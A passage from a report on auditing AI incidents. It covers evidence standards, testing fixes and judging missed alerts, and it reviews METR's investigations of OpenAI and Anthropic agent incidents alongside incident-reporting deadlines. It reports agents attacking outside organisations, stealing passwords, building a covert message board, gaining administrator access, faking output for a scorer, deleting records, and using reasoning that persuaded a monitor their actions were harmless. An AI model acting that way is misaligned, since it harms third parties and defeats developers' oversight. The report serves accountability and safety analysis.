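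All seven conclusions sound equally firm. The saved conversation is enough to support the first, but nothing the pharmacy has done so far could support the last.

### Seven conclusions and their minimum evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence a careful reader should accept for each kind of conclusion. Two rows follow published arguments. The other five are this report's own synthesis of the cases in earlier sections, and another auditor could reasonably require more evidence for some of them.

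| Conclusion | Minimum evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | A stored record of it, and a second record that the agent could not have altered | Synthesis |
| No other event occurred | A separately made list of all runs, a search that covers them, and an upper limit on the cases it could have missed | Synthesis |
| A rate | A fixed definition of a case, a count of comparable runs, a correction for the reviewer's errors, and an interval | Synthesis |
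| A motive | Actions that change across several situations as the motive predicts, as well as the model's words | Anthropic's correction of September 2026 |
| A cause | Reruns that change one thing, compared with reruns that change nothing | Pakhomov and Nijkamp's argument for executed counterfactuals |
| A fix works | Reruns of the old failure with the fix in place, and tests on cases its designers had not seen | Synthesis |
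| The deployed system is safe | Tests of the released version with its real safeguards, checks on live use, and a claim limited to a named harm and rate | Synthesis |

A transcript shows only that the harness stored some text, so the first row requires a second record before an auditor presents the event as established. An auditor can warn the affected organisations without one. In July, Anthropic began doing so within days of finding the attacks in its own transcripts. It was right not to wait for a second record, because a false alarm would have taken up a few hours of each organisation's time, while a delay could have left stolen passwords in use.

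The claim that nothing else happened covers every run, including those nobody stored, so an auditor can support only a weaker version. For example, a regulator could check a statement from the pharmacy that its reviewer model read every stored October conversation about adult doses and found no errors, and that the same model had found 57 of 60 planted errors.

A rate describes the population in which it was measured. AISI's rate of 8.2 per cent, for example, comes from seven models in one set of hacking tests, and no product has that mix of models and tasks. An auditor who applies a rate to a product has to argue that the product resembles the tested population in whatever causes the behaviour.

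A claim about a model's motive needs more evidence than a claim about a cause because it covers what the model would do in many situations. One experiment can establish that removing the librarian's false statement makes deletions rarer. To conclude that the agent wanted to finish the job regardless of the consequences, the auditor would also have to see it continue when the danger becomes clearer and stop when finishing no longer brings any reward, because each result alone has other explanations.

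Some careful work doesn't meet the table's standard for conclusions about causes. OpenAI asked whether ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour, and METR answered that it did. The ExploitGym paper estimates that agents can't exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs in the intended way. In METR's account, an agent with an impossible task looks for a way to cheat and searches for other versions of the software, which leads it to the package service where the message board was. The explanation is convincing, and the transcripts fit it at every step. But METR could not run the main model, so nobody has checked whether the board would still have formed without the impossible tasks. By the table's standard, METR has a well-supported hypothesis about the cause.

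### Testing a fix

OpenAI's experience in early July shows why a fix needs its own test. According to METR, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the package service on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July.

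The first agents in METR's set started at about 21:00 UTC that evening. By 17:00 the next day, agents were leaving one another messages again. Towards the end of METR's study period, they also regained administrator access. The repair had closed one flaw and removed the old messages, but agents could still write to the shared storage using only the permissions they needed to install packages. OpenAI could have found this out by giving a few dozen agents impossible tasks on the new copy and watching for messages.

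Fixes for rare failures are harder to test. At Anthropic's July rate of one attack in about 23,500 runs, a company would need about 70,500 clean runs, by the rule of three, to show that a change to its tests had lowered the rate at all. Testing the fix in a rebuilt scenario where the failure is common takes fewer runs, but the auditor then has to argue separately that the scenario resembles the real one.

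### From a tested checkpoint to the released product

A model that attacked a company during a test may differ from the product customers use in its weights, instructions, tools and safeguards. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. An auditor can report results from such a test as findings about the systems tested, but needs further evidence to apply them to the product, whether the results are good or bad.

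For a bad result, the auditor has to find out whether the product would have stopped the harm. The formula for the rate of harm in real use, *s* × *h*, therefore needs a third factor:

rate = *s* × *h* × *m*

The new factor, *m*, is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards miss. A test without safeguards measures only *h*, how often the model attempts harm once the dangerous situation arises. Suppose one task in 10,000 creates the situation, the model attempts harm in 30 per cent of those situations, and the safeguards miss 5 per cent of the attempts. The rate of missed attempts is then 1.5 per million tasks.

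The auditor should measure *m*, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards miss, on the model's own harmful attempts, with the safeguards running and the model free to try again. A company might instead get its 5 per cent from ordinary misuse, where the safeguards do well. That figure could be too low, because the same reasoning that led Mythos 5 to continue also persuaded a monitor that its actions were harmless. If the safeguards miss 90 per cent of attempts like that, the rate is 27 per million, 18 times the rate at 5 per cent.

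Good test results don't automatically carry over to deployment either. Anthropic's testing before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly, and had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That judgement is reasonable, and Anthropic's safeguards add some protection. But Anthropic also describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem, so the judgement still needs evidence from live use.

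The pharmacy can collect that evidence. After the repair, its staff could read 3,000 randomly chosen dose conversations. If they found no errors, the letter could say that wrong doses probably occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations. A regulator can decide whether that rate is low enough, but it can't do so if the letter only says "safe".

### Judging a missed warning

An audit also has to judge what people did before the incident. OpenAI's staff had seen an improvised message board in late May, and on 27 June they decided not to stop a run that had set off an alert. According to METR's timeline, agents had gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, the first time that OpenAI knows of. A reader who already knows about the Hugging Face incident will see these events as a series of warnings, but the staff saw them scattered among everything else that happened in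 those weeks.

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, measured how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance on average, while people who had read that the British won put it at more than half. Those who had read of a different ending gave that ending higher odds. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the result, and they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

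Hindsight bias leads people to exaggerate how predictable an event was. The related outcome bias leads them to mark down a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case in which a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

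Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that an auditor can't avoid hindsight bias just by trying to be fair. The auditor can instead count the similar alerts that did not lead to serious trouble. If the monitoring tool had raised 600 alerts of the same type and severity in two months, and only two had come from runs that led to serious trouble, the June alert would not have stood out. It would have stood out if those two had been among only eight such alerts.

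This count is easy to bias. An auditor who defines "similar" as "an alert about agents that later attacked Hugging Face" will find that the alert was unique. The definition should use only what responders could see on the day. The auditor must also follow up a sample of the alerts that led to nothing, because responders may not have investigated them properly.

An alert that doesn't stand out may still deserve a response. If stopping a run costs *c*, an intrusion costs *L*, and a share *p* of such alerts precede an intrusion that stopping would prevent, then stopping is worthwhile when:

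*p* × *L* > *c*

If stopping a run costs $20,000 and an intrusion costs $10 million, the company should stop a run whenever more than one alert in 500 is serious. Two in 600, or one in 300, is above that rate. The responders in this example would have been following a bad policy, though none of them had overlooked anything obvious. The company should change its rule for stopping runs, and retraining the responders would do little good.

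Another test is to mix the June alert with 50 others from the same month, remove the details that later became famous, and give the full set to experienced responders from another company. If most of the responders escalate the June alert and escalate few of the other alerts, the June alert was a clear warning. METR's brief excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so its review did not include either test.

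Hindsight is less of a problem in judging the days after 4 July, because OpenAI itself treated the outage as abnormal. It had already investigated, paused work and made repairs. An auditor has to judge whether restarting on 7 July was reasonable given the evidence OpenAI had then, including a 26 June transcript in which an agent described others using the service as a bulletin board. The answer depends on who had read that transcript by 7 July.

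Auditors need the same care when they read a model's reasoning. They should check the names of the library's other servers before concluding that the word "live" in this server's name should have stopped the agent. The word looks like an obvious warning after nine members have lost their library cards, but if a third of the library's test copies also have "live" in their names, the agent had much less reason to stop.

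### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

A company that counts the alerts it ignored has a stake in the result. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions. According to The Decoder, companies would track all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

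The proposal's first group of questions covers the behaviour: which models took part, what safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers the behaviour's origins: whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR wanted investigators to have permission to run the models, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones first to establish basic facts.

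The next day METR agreed terms with OpenAI for one of these narrower investigations. Six of the seven agreed questions, including those on concealment and collaboration, closely matched questions in the proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether the agents would have gone further, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's planned repairs.

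Judged against the table of evidence, these terms let METR establish events in detail and say a good deal about motive, but gave it little chance to reach conclusions about other incidents, training as a cause, or whether a fix would work. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first because a model first gained administrator access that day, and the last because it was the date of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Both reasons make sense for a study of that attack, but the end date excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

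OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The noted restrictions include a limit of 30 quoted passages of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100, so METR paraphrased others in the public version. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, which an outsider would need to judge where the behaviour came from.

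### Objections to the terms

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' later control of its systems, and pointed out that the researchers could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. Some also rejected the word "independent", arguing that a reviewer who needs a company's goodwill to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if the company pays no fee. Air-accident investigators in the United States have legal powers to obtain evidence, and they don't need an airline's permission to publish.

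METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it concedes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its claims. It argues that the terms were worth accepting because early outside access is very valuable and this review set a good precedent.

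Both sides have a point, because they compare the review with different alternatives. There was no legal power to compel access, so the alternative to METR's review in August 2026 was probably OpenAI's account alone. METR's report added a great deal to that account, including evidence that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set, which a company intent on hiding the agents' behaviour would have been unlikely to do. But the critics are right that a voluntary system covers only what a company chooses to disclose, and outside reviewers cannot ask for transcripts of an incident they don't know about. According to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

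Readers can also use METR's candour about its drafting to judge where to be careful. Pressure to preserve a relationship is more likely to affect emphasis and tone than a count of transcripts, so readers can rely more confidently on the figure of 96 transcripts with faked output than on METR's praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

### Wider access for the Claude incidents

METR's agreement with Anthropic on the four Claude incidents is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic permits its employees to share confidential information with METR, and intends to extend the initial eight-week period for as long as METR considers necessary. METR's access to transcripts from other periods matters most, because it lets METR look for similar behaviour beyond the cases Anthropic selected. Anthropic's summary of the terms doesn't cover whether METR can run the models or whether Anthropic can edit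 the report.

A search in November 2026 found no published METR report on these incidents. Eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September would have ended on 4 November, but Anthropic did not give a starting date, and the two organisations can extend the agreement. The lack of a report by then is therefore weak evidence of anything. METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn, which readers could mistake for it. Their terms differ from each other and from those of the OpenAI review:

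| Subject | What METR could use | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers, over six days | Could remove non-public information |
| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could remove text or block publication |
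| Anthropic's assessment of automated research (November) | Internal data and staff interviews, over about 11 weeks | Could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| The four Claude incidents | Transcripts, including from other periods, and staff, for at least eight weeks | Absent from Anthropic's summary |

The October review was light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it, and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

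Letting companies block publication can mislead readers even when every published review is honest. Suppose half of all reviews are unfavourable and companies block 80 per cent of those. Of every 100 reviews, readers will see 50 favourable and 10 unfavourable, so 83 per cent of published reviews will be favourable. Someone who judges the industry by these reviews will think too well of it. Reviewers can prevent this by announcing each engagement when it starts, as Anthropic did for the four incidents. Readers will then notice if no report appears.

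Redaction can make an independent review harder to check, as it did in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's work was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

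That is a serious reason to keep the details private, but it means outsiders can't repeat METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement. A second reviewer with the same private access could check that judgement without publishing the details.

### Reporting deadlines

Companies increasingly have to report before they can know much. The main rules in late 2026 are these:

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
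|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | The supplier becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 days after a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
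| EU code of practice, for signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Many of the incidents described here might not have triggered these duties. California's definition mostly concerns death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may fall outside it. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that faked their output for an imagined scorer meet that description. Article 73 may cover little before December 2027.

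The deadlines are short compared with the time it takes to produce good evidence. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 27 July, a five-day limit on 29 July and a 15-day limit on 8 August. Anthropic published its resampling experiments on 9 September, 47 days after 24 July. By any of these deadlines, a company will usually be able to report little more than the events themselves.

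That is enough to let authorities and victims respond, which is the deadline's purpose. The EU's rules allow for this, since Article 73 lets a supplier send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The code of practice requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

A reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it doesn't make the company look for incidents. Even under a 24-hour limit, Anthropic would not have reported its January incident before August. Companies would be more likely to find such cases early if the rule also required them to search their evaluation logs at fixed intervals.

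### Labelling a first account and correcting it

Haste causes the most trouble when a company adds an explanation to a report that only needed facts. Anthropic partly blamed haste for its July explanation, but it could have disclosed the three intrusions on the same day without explaining why Claude carried them out. To respond, victims needed to know the times, the addresses and which passwords were stolen, not what the model believed.

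The library's first report could be just as plain:

> This is version 1, written on Tuesday, 36 hours after we discovered the incident. An agent sent a command that deleted 412 records from the live membership database. Nine members have reported problems, and we expect more. We have the agent's full transcript and have not yet compared it with the database backup. We don't know why the agent did this. The next update is due on Friday.

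This contains a version number, a time, the source of each fact, a known gap and a date for the next version. It doesn't state a cause, so the library won't have to withdraw one. If the director feels she has to offer an explanation, she can list two or three possible ones and describe the test that would distinguish between them.

A correction should give the old and new wording of the claim and the evidence that changed it. The company should keep the first version available, with a link to the correction at the top. Anthropic's September assessment did the most important part of this by restating the company's July account, explaining why the evidence for it had been too weak, and describing the experiments behind the new account.

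The correction also has to reach everyone who relied on the first account. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a claim by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. If so, legislators had received the weaker explanation directly and might never have seen a new post on the company's website. The library should keep a list of everyone who gets version 1, including the nine members and the agent's supplier, and send each of them version 2.
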